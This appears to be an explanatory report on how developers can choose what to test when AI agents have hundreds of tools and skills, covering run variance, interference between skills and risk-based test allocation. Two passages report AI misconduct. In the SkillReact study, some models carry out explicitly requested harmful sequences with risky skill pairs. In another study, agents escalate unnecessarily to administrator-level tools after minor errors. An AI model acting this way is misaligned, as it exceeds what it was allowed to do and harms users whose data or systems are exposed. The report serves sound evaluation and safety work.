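# Deciding what to test when an AI agent has more tools and skills than can be tested

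## Agent tools, skills and the cost of testing them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, such as reading files, searching databases, writing code or sending messages. It acts through tools, which are functions that run outside the model, and it often uses skills, which are packages of written instructions for particular kinds of work. Some agents now have hundreds of each. Before a release, developers can run far fewer tests than they would need to try every combination of tools and skills, so they have to decide what to test, how often, and what to release with little or no testing.

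### Tools, harnesses and MCP servers

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. The harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. When the model writes a call to one of them, such as a file search for the word "invoice", the harness carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the whole conversation so far before writing each new step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe this loop as a chain that begins with a starting context, then alternates between responses from the model and replies from the environment until the agent stops.

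An agent picks a tool the same way it produces any other text. Typically no separate rule matches tasks to tools, and rewording a tool's description or adding a tool to the list changes the text the model bases its choice on. This also means that nobody can test a model's tool use without a harness, so evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes this point in its definitions.

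Many tools come from outside the company that runs the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in late 2024 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is a common standard for connecting them. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and sometimes data and prompt templates, to any AI application that follows the standard. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* reports more than 20,000 public servers. The application, which the MCP documentation calls the host, connects to one or more servers. In the 28 July version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026), both sides declare which features they support, and the host enforces the security boundaries. Servers and clients can also change independently, which makes testing harder because a tool may behave differently next month even if the agent's developers have changed nothing.

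### Skills and how an agent loads them

Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, found that researchers use the word "skill" for at least six different things, including Python functions, stored memories and small add-ons to a model's weights. The kind that has spread most visibly is a folder. Under the open Agent Skills standard, which Anthropic originally developed, the folder must contain a file named SKILL.md with a name, a short description and instructions. It may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents.

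An agent loads a skill in three stages. At startup the harness shows the model only the name and description of each installed skill. If a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md. It then follows the instructions, opening other files or running scripts as needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF documents as an example. To fill in a form, the agent reads SKILL.md, then a second file about forms, and can run a ready-made script that extracts the form's fields.

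Everything after the first stage depends on that short description. If it is too broad, the skill loads for the wrong tasks, and if it is too narrow, the skill never loads. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* warns that a precise description matters more as the number of skills grows. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that examining every skill in a very large library would take too much time and text, so a search first picks out a small set for the agent to work from.

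*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,014,000 public skills in a snapshot from spring 2026, compared with about 37,000 in January. Some 1.77 million came from marketplaces and most of the rest from GitHub. The count excludes duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of distinct skills is probably lower. Quality is uneven, with an average score of 6.2 on a 12-point scale for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. Anthropic has noticed that most skill authors are experts in their subject who lack the means to tell whether a skill works with a new model or whether an edit improved it. Some libraries contain hundreds or thousands of skills, many of which come without test results.

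### Runs, verifiers and the evidence that skills help

A run is one attempt by an agent at one test task, and a verifier is the check that decides whether the run passed. If the task is to book a flight, a sound verifier looks for the booking in the reservation database, because the agent may say it booked the flight when it did not. Verifiers can be short programs, other language models given a scoring guide, or people. Programs are cheap and repeatable, but they reject good answers that their programmers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. A failed run may therefore reflect a problem with the agent, the verifier or both.

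SkillsBench is the main evidence that skills improve results. Its current version has 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to cybersecurity, each with a program as its verifier. Li and colleagues ran every task with and without skills that people had written and reviewed, on 18 combinations of model and harness, three times each. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, though the gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. (Older figures still circulate. The survey by Ding and colleagues, for instance, quotes a version with 86 tasks and seven combinations.)

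The average gain of 16.6 points is best read as the effect of good skills on tasks that suit them. The researchers took their skills from the top quarter of the quality scale and rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Both choices are reasonable in a benchmark about skills, but they increase the average gain. A skill downloaded at random from a marketplace will probably help less. When agents wrote their own skills, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills on the three combinations that the researchers tried, partly because the agents often never opened what they had written.

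Even with reviewed skills, agents scored lower than they did without skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 runs per condition, so chance could explain any single drop. But the researchers found plausible causes when they read transcripts from such tasks. Some skills prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would do, and others replaced a better method that the model would have used on its own.

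Agents do not always open the skills installed for them, so the number of runs can overstate how much a skill has been tested. Across the 18 combinations, the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one of the task's skills ranged from 46% to 99%. At 46%, about 23 of every 50 runs with a skill installed would test its instructions.

### Why one run is not enough

An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate business software, one model attempted the same task three times from an identical starting state, and its scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1.

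Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between repeated runs of the same setup. They ran SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, ten times on each of 12 setups, for a total of 60,000 task runs. The setups combined three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings. Researchers usually run such a benchmark once and publish the score. Here, that score would have varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten repetitions they picked. One setup scored between 28.8% and 32.4% with nothing changed.

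Reducing the model's randomness does not fix this. At a "temperature" of zero, a model should always choose its most likely next word, but rounding and the way servers group requests still produce differences, and the scores varied about as much as before. These differences can start with a single word. In two runs at temperature zero, the task was to add a method to a class named Paginator. The runs matched for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

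Repetition is the remedy, and it is expensive. If repeated scores have a standard deviation σ and a developer wants to detect a true difference δ between two agents, the standard formula for the number of repetitions per agent is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where 1.96 stands for the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points, a two-point difference needs nine repetitions and a one-point difference needs 36, the same figures that Bjarnason and colleagues give. Each repetition is the whole benchmark. Comparing two versions of an agent closely enough to see a two-point change therefore takes 2 × 9 × 500, or 9,000 runs. The researchers used open-weight models and only one kind of task, so the exact σ will differ elsewhere. Smaller test suites are noisier still: with 50 similar tasks in place of 500, σ would be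 about three times as large.

An average can also hide unreliability that matters to users. An agent that passes a task 75% of the time passes it three times in a row only 42% of the time. One of the agents in the 60,000-run experiment solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts.

### What a run costs

The cost per test varies by a factor of about 80, from $0.06 to $4.77, across the 36 entries listed on 19 November on the *SkillsBench* (2026) leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that tests models. Price is a poor guide to quality. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest score, 69.8%, at $0.09 per test, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6% at $4.52. Cost also depends on who measures it. For Claude Opus 4.8 in the harness OpenHands, Vals AI reported $4.77 per test, while Li and colleagues reported $14.02 per run with skills, so developers have to measure their own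 costs.

At the leaderboard's prices, 10,000 runs cost between $600 and $47,700. The time is manageable if they run in parallel. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 11 minutes per run, so 10,000 runs would take about 77 days one after another, but a little over seven hours with 256 running at a time, as in SkillsBench.

Using cheap models does not, however, reduce the work of producing the tasks. SkillsBench kept 87 of the 400 candidate tasks it received from 142 contributors. Maintainers spent at least half an hour reviewing each candidate that passed the automatic checks. A library of 200 items with five tasks for each would need 1,000 tasks, which at that rate would take at least 500 hours to review, plus any time spent correcting verifiers.

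### A library of 200 and a budget of 10,000 runs

Suppose a company has an agent with 200 tools and skills. Ten take irreversible actions, such as sending a payment. Another 40 make reversible changes, such as moving a calendar entry, and the remaining 150 only read information. The company has a budget of 10,000 runs for each release, which is generous by current standards and slightly more than the 9,396 runs behind the main SkillsBench result.

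Splitting the budget evenly gives each item 50 runs. If an item passes 45 of them, its measured pass rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is much too imprecise to certify a payment tool. The even split also spends 7,500 runs on items that only read data, but only 500 on the ten whose mistakes are permanent.

Testing tools and skills one at a time misses problems that appear only when they are used together. Items that work well alone can interfere with one another, and adding one can make the agent fail tasks it used to pass. A set of 200 items contains 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 / 2) and 1,313,400 triples (200 × 199 × 198 / 6). Ten runs for each pair and triple, which is still a small number, would cost as follows at the prices of the two models above.

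| Unit of testing | Number | Runs at ten each | Release budgets needed | Cost at $0.09 a run | Cost at $4.52 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | 200 | 2,000 | 0.2 | $180 | $9,040 |
| Pairs | 19,900 | 199,000 | 19.9 | $17,910 | $899,480 |
| Triples | 1,313,400 | 13,134,000 | 1,313.4 | $1.2 million | $59.4 million |

A determined company could pay to test the pairs with the cheaper model. But these counts leave out order, task, model and harness, which also affect the result. Looking up an account and then paying it is a different sequence from paying first, and counting both orders doubles the pairs to 39,800. With five tasks and three models, the ordered pairs become 597,000 cases, or almost six million runs at ten each. Testing more than one harness would multiply the total again, but SkillsBench suggests that the harness should be included. With the same skills, Claude Opus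 4.7 passed 61.2% of runs in the Claude Code harness and 53.1% in OpenHands.

All these totals assume that each run tests one combination. A run with 20 items switched on contains 190 pairs, although a failure does not show which pair, if any, caused it.

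## How tools and skills change one another's results

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* defines interference as a loss of effectiveness when reasonable tools or agents are present together. The agent may fail the task, or finish it with more steps, a higher cost, or more trouble recovering from errors.

Microsoft's example is a team of agents that works with GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The team can visit the site in a browser, type commands in a terminal or call GitHub's MCP server. Any one of these would be enough, but with all three the team has to choose at every step and can lose track of each tool's state. Switching to another version of the code in the browser doesn't switch it in the terminal, and permission to use the MCP server doesn't log the browser in.

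### Choosing from a larger library

To find out how common the conditions for interference are, Microsoft researchers tried to run MCP servers from two public registries and kept 1,470 after removing duplicates, empty servers and those that failed to start. The program they wrote for this, the MCP Interviewer, lists what a server offers, uses the language model GPT-4.1 to plan tests that call every tool at least once, and records the outputs and errors.

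The survey found 775 tools with name collisions, and 32 servers offered a tool called "search". When an agent connects to two such servers, some software stops with an error, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each name. Prefixes keep the software from confusing the tools, but the model still has to choose between similarly named tools such as "websearch", "web_search" and "search_web".

Tools also share limited space in the conversation. The median tool returned 98 tokens, but 16 of the 1,312 tools that the Interviewer called successfully averaged more than 128,000, which is more than GPT-4o can read at once and leaves little or no room for the agent's other tools. GPT-4.1 also judged that 3,536 of the 5,983 results that servers had not flagged as errors contained one, so a test that relied on the flag would have counted many failures as successes.

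The survey counts hazards and does not measure how often they cause failures. The Interviewer inspects servers one at a time, many popular servers need a login it did not have, and nobody connects an agent to all 1,470 servers. Measuring those failures requires a different experiment, in which researchers keep the right skill in the library and add others around it.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, did this with artificial skills. (This is a different Li from the author of *Dynamic Agent Skills*.) Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, received a task and a list of 5 to 200 short skill descriptions, and had to reply with the identifier of the right skill. They chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. A simple curve fits the results closely:

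accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, α was about 0.97, κ was 91.8 and γ was 1.72, which gives an accuracy of roughly 90% at 20 skills, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* reports a smaller drop in selection accuracy for this study, from 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills to 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. These figures may come from another version of the experiment. In both accounts, selection is reliable with a couple of dozen skills and much worse with a few hundred, but the figures differ too much to use either set as a forecast, especially for newer models.

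Similarity between skills mattered at least as much as their number. Li paired some skills with another that had a similar description but a different function, such as one that adds numbers and one that averages them. Both models chose correctly every time from 20 distinct skills, but their accuracy was 18 to 30 percentage points lower when the 20 were ten such pairs. Adding an averaging skill could therefore make an agent less reliable at choosing its existing addition skill, even if the new skill works perfectly.

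In Li's experiment the models had to name a skill, but a working agent can also carry on without one. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, installed the relevant skill in the Claude Code harness, either alone or with 9, 19 or 29 randomly chosen others. The main drop came between one skill and ten, mostly in the weaker models, and larger libraries made little further difference. In most failures the agent opened no skill at all. It rarely opened a wrong one, and when it did, that skill usually had a broad description, such as one for software architecture.

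Strong models handle libraries of this size well. In the main SKILL-USE test, GPT-5.5 and two Claude Opus models opened the right skill in 94% to 97% of runs in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 32% of runs in Claude Code, but in 65% in Codex, OpenAI's harness. A developer who changes the harness therefore needs to recheck whether the agent opens its skills.

Even strong models open fewer of the right skills when the library is much larger. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) took 82 SkillsBench tasks, kept the right skills installed, and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones from a public marketplace. Three open-weight models opened 73.6% of the right skills with no extras, 53.3% with 100 extras and 27.4% with 1,000. The share of runs in which they opened no skills rose from 9.3% to 51.6%.

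When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to pick skills, without doing the task, the models still found 73.9% of the right ones among the same 1,000 extras. That is far better than the 20% in Li's experiment with 200 skills, probably because the models were newer and the extra skills had little to do with the tasks. Agents seem to have difficulty because they often don't check their library while working on a task. Some wrote a plan to open three skills and then opened only one.

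Pass rates can hide this drop in skill use. The share of tasks that the three models passed at least once in three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%, much less than their use of skills did. On a subset of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, while the share of the right skills that it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. It solved many of the tasks without the skills, so its pass rate was weak evidence of whether they worked. Tests with the larger library also used more input tokens, averaging 1.95 million per run with 1,000 extra skills, compared with 485,000 with none.

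One remedy is to give the agent a shortlist of skills. When a language model first chose up to five skills for each task, the success rate with 1,000 extras returned to 51.6%. A simple search for skills whose descriptions were similar in meaning to the task raised it to 46.5%. But *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar search lowered the score. With a library of 1,000 skills, GPT-5.2 Codex scored 27.4 when it could see all of them and 21.5 when the search gave it up to eight. The search missed helper skills, such as file converters, that a task needs but its description does not mention. A search that also followed dependencies between skills raised the score to 34.4. Skills can therefore help as well as hinder one another, and developers also have to test the method that picks the shortlist.

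### Skills that change results without being opened

An agent always sees a skill's description, so a skill can affect a run even if the agent never opens it. In a further experiment on ten tasks, again with 1,000 irrelevant skills, *Lost in Implicit Routing* replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and locations with placeholders of about the same length. The models opened 73.5% of the right skills when there were no irrelevant ones, 18.6% when the irrelevant skills had their original text, and 63.9% when they had placeholders. Hiding only the descriptions worked almost as well, though that variant had just one run per task and model. Most of the drop came from the wording of the irrelevant descriptions rather than the length of the list.

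*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) studied how an entire skill library affects an agent's results. Each of three agents attempted 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks. They attempted each one four times, once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for 5,832 runs in total. Each library had 3 to 23 skills, which automated tools had written from the agent's failures on the same benchmark.

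Comparing each run with skills to the run without them gives 4,374 comparisons. In 553 of these, the agent failed without skills and passed with them (a gain), and in 324 the reverse happened (a regression). Overall, skills led to 229 more passes, an improvement of 5.2 percentage points, because the regressions cancelled 59% of the gains.

| Tasks | Model | Comparisons | Tasks on which the agent opened a skill | Gains | Regressions |
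|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury documents | MiniMax-M2.7 | 282 | 73–91% | 45 | 31 |
| Treasury documents | GPT-5.4-mini | 282 | 99–100% | 44 | 37 |
| Treasury documents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 282 | 34–45% | 33 | 13 |
| Spreadsheets | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1,176 | 5–14% | 155 | 115 |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4-mini | 1,176 | 0–1% | 88 | 73 |
| Spreadsheets | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,176 | 49–81% | 188 | 55 |

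Counting gains and regressions separately can change which library looks best. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Treasury questions, the library with the most gains (12) also had the most regressions (7), while the one with the fewest gains (10) had 2 regressions and the best overall result.

Tank and Nama read the transcripts of all 81 regressions on the Treasury questions. In 59 of them, the agent had opened a skill whose procedure led it to the wrong data. One question asked how much public-works spending had changed between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent subtracted 407 from 549 and correctly answered 142. With skills, it subtracted correctly but used 949 instead of 549 as the figure for 1934, and answered 542.

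In another 14 regressions, the agent opened no skill, but the researchers found signs that a skill's description had influenced it, which they call osmosis. On a question about customs duties, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right without skills but gave the same wrong figure with each of the three libraries, without opening a skill. Two of the descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", which matched the change in its answer. On the spreadsheet tasks, the researchers attributed 70 of the 243 regressions to osmosis and traced another 32 to the verifier, which could not calculate some correct formulas. One of the two researchers assigned all the labels for the Treasury questions, and nobody checked them independently.

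Some of these changes must be chance, because each agent attempted each task only once per condition. Suppose a library has no effect and an agent passes a task 90% of the time. In 9% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.1), the run without skills will pass and the run with skills will fail. The reverse is equally likely, so chance alone produces about as many gains as regressions.

The spreadsheet results for GPT-5.4-mini look a lot like this. The agent almost never opened a skill, yet it had 88 gains and 73 regressions. Descriptions may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, but ordinary variation would produce much the same pattern. All three libraries are also compared with the same run without skills, so a single lucky pass in that run can count as three regressions. The researchers treat a task changing in the same direction with several libraries as a sign of osmosis, and the shared run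 weakens that evidence.

On average, chance can only add to the number of apparent regressions, so 324 is best treated as an upper estimate of the tasks that skills broke. The net improvement is also less certain than it looks, because only three of the 18 combinations of agent, task set and library showed an effect that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three were Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets. The masking experiment is better evidence that unopened descriptions matter, since it used three runs per task and model and changed only the text of the irrelevant entries. It is still unclear how often those descriptions turn a pass into a failure.

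Tank and Nama recommend testing an agent with no skill library, with only the skills' descriptions, and with the complete skills. Repeating each condition would separate the effect of the descriptions from chance, but it would not identify which description was responsible. Developers can investigate that by switching skills off at random.

### Capabilities that combine

Two skills together can also create a security risk that neither creates alone. If one skill reads private files and another sends data over the internet, an agent with both can send private files to a stranger. Reviewing each skill separately would not reveal this risk.

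Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how common such pairs are. Their system, SkillReact, scans a skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data and starting other programs, and checks for ten forbidden combinations of them. The researchers scanned 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and found that 869 matched a forbidden combination by themselves. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs (651 × 650 / 2), of which the scanner flagged 47,075, or 22.25%.

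Many of the flags were false alarms. The scanner looks for patterns in text, so a web address in a skill's documentation can count as internet access. To estimate how many flags were real, a human auditor reviewed 200 of them, 20 for each forbidden combination. With each combination weighted by how often it occurred, the auditor upheld 18.2% (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). The true uncertainty is probably wider, because there was only one auditor, who saw two language models' verdicts before deciding.

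The 22.25% is the share of pairs that were flagged, while the 18.2% is the share of audited matches that were real. A pair can match several forbidden combinations, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches, from which the audit drew its sample. If 18.2% of all the matches are real, there are about 14,400 real matches. Every risky pair has at least one real match, so at most about 14,400 pairs are risky, or 6.8% of all pairs. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.05%, but that is correct only if each pair's matches are either all real or all false, which the audit did not test.

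Even a real match only means that the agent could do something harmful. To see whether it would, Wang and colleagues gave models pairs of skills and directly asked for a harmful sequence of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the whole sequence in all nine trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted only the first step in eight trials and refused in the other. The skills and the request were the same for all three, so the difference came from the models.

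The researchers also kept the request the same and changed the skills, using six models from other companies. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with the risky pair, so installing the risky pair did not make them more willing. However, the models could only reply in text, and the request was explicit in every trial. The experiment does not cover accidents, such as an agent including part of a private document in a web search because both skills seemed useful.

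SkillReact also suggests a check for developers to run whenever they install a skill. The check combines the new skill's capabilities with those of the installed skills and looks for forbidden combinations that the new skill completes. It blocks the installation if a combination is critical and warns the developer if it is less severe. A second mode lists the pairs responsible, with the evidence for each. Both modes take less than a millisecond and use none of the evaluation budget.

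The check is less useful for a large library. It reports only new combinations, so once a library contains all ten, every later skill will pass. The list of pairs still works, but it becomes long. In a library of 20 skills drawn at random from the 651, the scanner would flag about 42 of the 190 pairs, most of them wrongly. The list is therefore better for choosing which pairs to examine than for deciding what to install.

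### What one new item does to earlier evidence

Suppose the company with 200 tools and skills adds one more. The new item forms 200 new pairs, and testing each pair ten times would take 2,000 runs, a fifth of the budget for the release. The results for the original 200 items also become less certain, because they came from an agent that chose from a different list, saw different descriptions and perhaps had fewer capabilities. Repeating 50 runs for each of those items would use the entire 10,000-run budget. The company cannot do this after every addition, so it has to decide which results it can still trust, and to do that it needs a record of the library, model and harness used for each result.

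A new tool or skill is most likely to affect items with similar names or descriptions, and those that complete a forbidden combination of capabilities with it. Developers can find many of these items without running the agent. Existing logs also show which skills the agent opened, and if it opens a skill less often, that can reveal a problem while the pass rate still looks good. A quick test that asks the model to name the right skill is a poor substitute for real runs, because an agent working on a task may never open a skill that it can easily recognize.

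Removing a tool or skill can also make earlier results unreliable. A report-writing skill that depends on another skill to convert files may pass all its tests and then fail when someone deletes the converter.

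## Ranking tools by likelihood and severity of failure

The company with 200 tools and skills has to choose which ones to test most. Software engineers faced the same choice long before AI agents existed, and a common solution is risk-based testing. They estimate how likely each part of a system is to fail and how much harm the failure would do, then concentrate on the parts where the product of the two is largest. Felderer and Schieferdecker (2019), in *A taxonomy of risk-based testing*, call this product the risk exposure:

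risk exposure = probability of failure × harm if it happens

For example, a payment tool with a 1% chance of a $10,000 error has an exposure of $100. So does a search tool with a 50% chance of a $200 error.

### From a bank's test plan to an international standard

*Risk Based Testing and Metrics* (Amland, 1999) describes an early worked example, a project that rebuilt a retail banking system in 1994 and 1995. The system had 730,000 lines of code, about 300 online transactions and about 300 batch programs, which process many records at once. Midway through construction, the team realized it could not write detailed test scripts for everything in time. The software vendor and its customer agreed to test every function to a minimum level and add extra tests for the riskiest ones.

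For the batch functions, a group of managers, designers, programmers and maintenance staff rated the cost of a fault from 1 to 3, once for the vendor and once for the customer, and averaged the two. They also rated four signs that a function might contain a fault, and gave each sign a weight: new or changed functionality (5), poor design (5), complexity (3) and size (1). The function "Close Account" scored 2, 2, 3 and 2 on these signs. The weighted total is 5×2 + 5×2 + 3×3 + 1×2 = 31, or 7.75 when divided by the number of signs. Dividing again by 10.5, the result for a function with the worst rating on every sign, gives a "probability" of 0.74. With an average cost of 2, the exposure is 1.48. (Amland's caption gives 7.00 as the divisor, but that would make the probability greater than 1.)

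The 0.74 is a relative score, not a 74% chance that the function contained a fault. It is good enough for sorting functions but not for calculations that need real probabilities. The cost scale stops at 3, so it cannot show that one failure would be a hundred times worse than another.

The team kept revising its priorities during testing. The customer named the 20 online transactions it considered most critical, and the team ran extra tests on these and on any transaction with more than ten faults. To pass, a transaction had to go through at least an hour of continuous testing by a specialist without an error. Amland reports that the project took fewer hours than originally estimated, but this does not show that the method found more of the serious faults.

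*Risk-Based Testing* (Bach, 2008) reduces the method to three steps: list the risks in order of priority, run tests that explore each one, and shift effort as old risks disappear and new ones emerge. Bach first published the article in November 1999, the same month as Amland's conference paper, and reposted it in 2008.

Risk analysis later became part of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an international series of standards for software testing. *A Taxonomy to Assess and Tailor Risk-based Testing in Recent Testing Standards* (Großmann, Felderer and colleagues, 2019) describes the planning process in the 2013 edition. Planners study the context, identify and analyse the risks, choose ways to reduce them, and design the test strategy accordingly. The standard gives little concrete guidance on these steps, so companies use more detailed methods. One of them, PRISMA, sorts items by likelihood and impact into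 four quadrants, each tested differently. Items in the high-risk quadrant may get more test cases, more reviews, stricter rules for when testing can stop, or more experienced testers.

### Estimating severity

For an agent's tool, severity depends mainly on whether its actions can be undone, what data it can read, how much money it can move, and how many people or records a single call can affect. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a scale for financial institutions that is based mostly on reversibility:

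| What the tool does | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Data warehouse queries, internal dashboards |
| Reads from an external service | 1.0 | Market data feeds |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | Drafts, changes to a staging database |
| Makes irreversible changes | 5.0 | Trades, credit decisions, wire transfers |

Under this scale, a tool that reads employees' salaries gets a lower weight than one that reads public share prices. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels that also reflect how sensitive the data is, from reading public information to destructive or security-critical actions. Yang, Bu and colleagues labelled 3,600 tools and found that a tool's original category was a poor guide to its level, even though finance had more high-risk tools than sports or music. So developers have to rate tools one by one.

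Neither scale uses dollar amounts, and the weights in the table are probably too close together. A mistaken wire transfer can easily cost more than ten times as much as a mistaken dashboard query. A rough estimate in dollars is more useful for deciding how many tests to run, even if accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

Adding up the weights of many tools can also put the wrong agents first. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. They rate each agent's potential impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5. A simple score would multiply these two ratings and add the weights of all the tools, which gives the indexer 2×1 + 60×0.5 = 32. By the same formula, an agent that values collateral for loans would score only 7×3 + 8 = 29. To correct this, they cap the total for tools at 20 and reduce its influence:

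score = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × min(total tool weight, 20)

The indexer now scores 9.2 and the collateral agent 15.8. But the cap creates another problem, because 60 read-only tools and four irreversible ones both get a tool score of 20, so only the impact and autonomy ratings can separate them. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) avoids both problems by using the agent's most dangerous tool instead of a sum. A company that wants to rank individual tools doesn't need to add them up.

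All these ratings are partly subjective. Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents with two formulas to see how much the choice of formula mattered. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73 (identical rankings would give 1), but the formulas gave the same risk label to only six of the 13 agents (46%). A company should therefore be more confident in the order of its list than in a label such as "high", and should not decide whether to test something based on the label alone.

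### Estimating likelihood

Felderer and Schieferdecker list several reasons to expect more failures, including complexity, new technology, frequent changes, past defects and inexperienced developers. Most of these apply to agents. Developers should rate a new skill, a recently edited skill or a tool whose supplier can change it without notice as more likely to fail than a tool that has worked unchanged for a year. When they count a skill's past failures, they should include only runs in which the agent opened that skill.

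A tool that is called more often has more chances to fail. If a search tool returns a wrong result in 1% of calls, 10,000 calls will produce about 100 errors. Logs record how often an agent calls each tool, but they can understate the use of powerful tools, which agents may turn to when something else breaks.

Yang and colleagues tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered the agent three tools with limited privileges and three with broader ones, such as an administrator's override, and any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each limited tool returned a temporary error. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The test would have missed most of these cases if every tool had worked the first time. Across 11 models, the share of scenarios in which the agent used a broader tool unnecessarily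 ranged from less than 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B.

The probability of a rare, severe failure is harder to estimate because there may be no past cases to count. If a company sets a payment tool's probability of failure to zero because it has never failed, the tool's exposure will also be zero, no matter how much money it can move. The company can avoid this by pooling the records of similar tools or by setting a minimum probability for every tool. It can also follow Amland's example and run extra tests on anything the customer considers critical, even if it has no recorded faults.

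New skills have no record either. Static assessment, which judges a skill from its text and files without running it, can provide a first estimate with little work. In *SkillCT*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored 4,098 public skills on nine qualities. They calculated three from the text alone, such as how well the description matches the instructions. The other six, which include whether different models use the skill in the same way and how well it handles requests outside its scope, required model runs or human judgment. To estimate those six for a new skill, they average the scores of the eight most similar skills in the collection, giving closer matches more weight.

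The researchers checked the estimates on 820 skills kept out of the collection. The correlation with the full assessment was 0.67 for requests outside a skill's scope, but only 0.25 for consistency across models. Squared, these correlations mean that the estimates account for about 45% of the variation between skills on the first measure and 6% on the second. A developer would learn almost nothing from the second estimate about which skills will behave differently with a new model.

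Even the full assessment measures failure only indirectly, because the consistency scores are based on comparing models' plans and tool choices, not on whether the task succeeded. There is some evidence that the scores are related to success. When Sun and colleagues revised skills to raise their scores, the average success rate of two models rose from 89.6% to 96.0%. The revisions helped, but this doesn't show that the skills with the lowest scores are the most likely to fail.

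Human readers can also misjudge a skill. Three annotators rated how well 140 skills handled requests outside their scope, and their scores averaged 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.92 in the full assessment. They often treated missing limits in the text as a weakness, but the agents frequently refused unsuitable requests anyway. Static scores and expert readings are most useful for ordering items of similar severity, such as the company's 150 read-only tools and skills. Developers should replace them with test results when they have some.

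### Turning exposure into a number of runs

Each extra run on the same tool is worth less than the one before, because earlier runs may already have found the fault. This is a reason to give a tool with ten times the exposure fewer than ten times the runs.

Suppose that a tool has a fault and that each run has a small probability *a* of revealing it. The probability that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − a)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−an). If developers fix every fault they find, a tool with an initial exposure of E has a remaining exposure of E × exp(−an). With a total of N runs, the company wants to

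minimize Σ Eᵢ × exp(−a nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N and nᵢ ≥ 0

where Eᵢ and nᵢ are the exposure and number of runs for item i.

One more run on an item reduces its remaining exposure by about a × Eᵢ × exp(−a nᵢ). If this reduction is larger for one item than for another, the company can do better by moving a run to the first from the second. In the best allocation, the reduction must therefore be equal for all the items that get tested, which means that they all end with the same remaining exposure, c. Solving Eᵢ × exp(−a nᵢ) = c gives

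nᵢ = (1/a) × ln(Eᵢ / c) if Eᵢ is greater than c, and nᵢ = 0 otherwise

The size of the budget determines c. Items that start below c get no runs, and for the rest, the number of runs grows with the logarithm of exposure.

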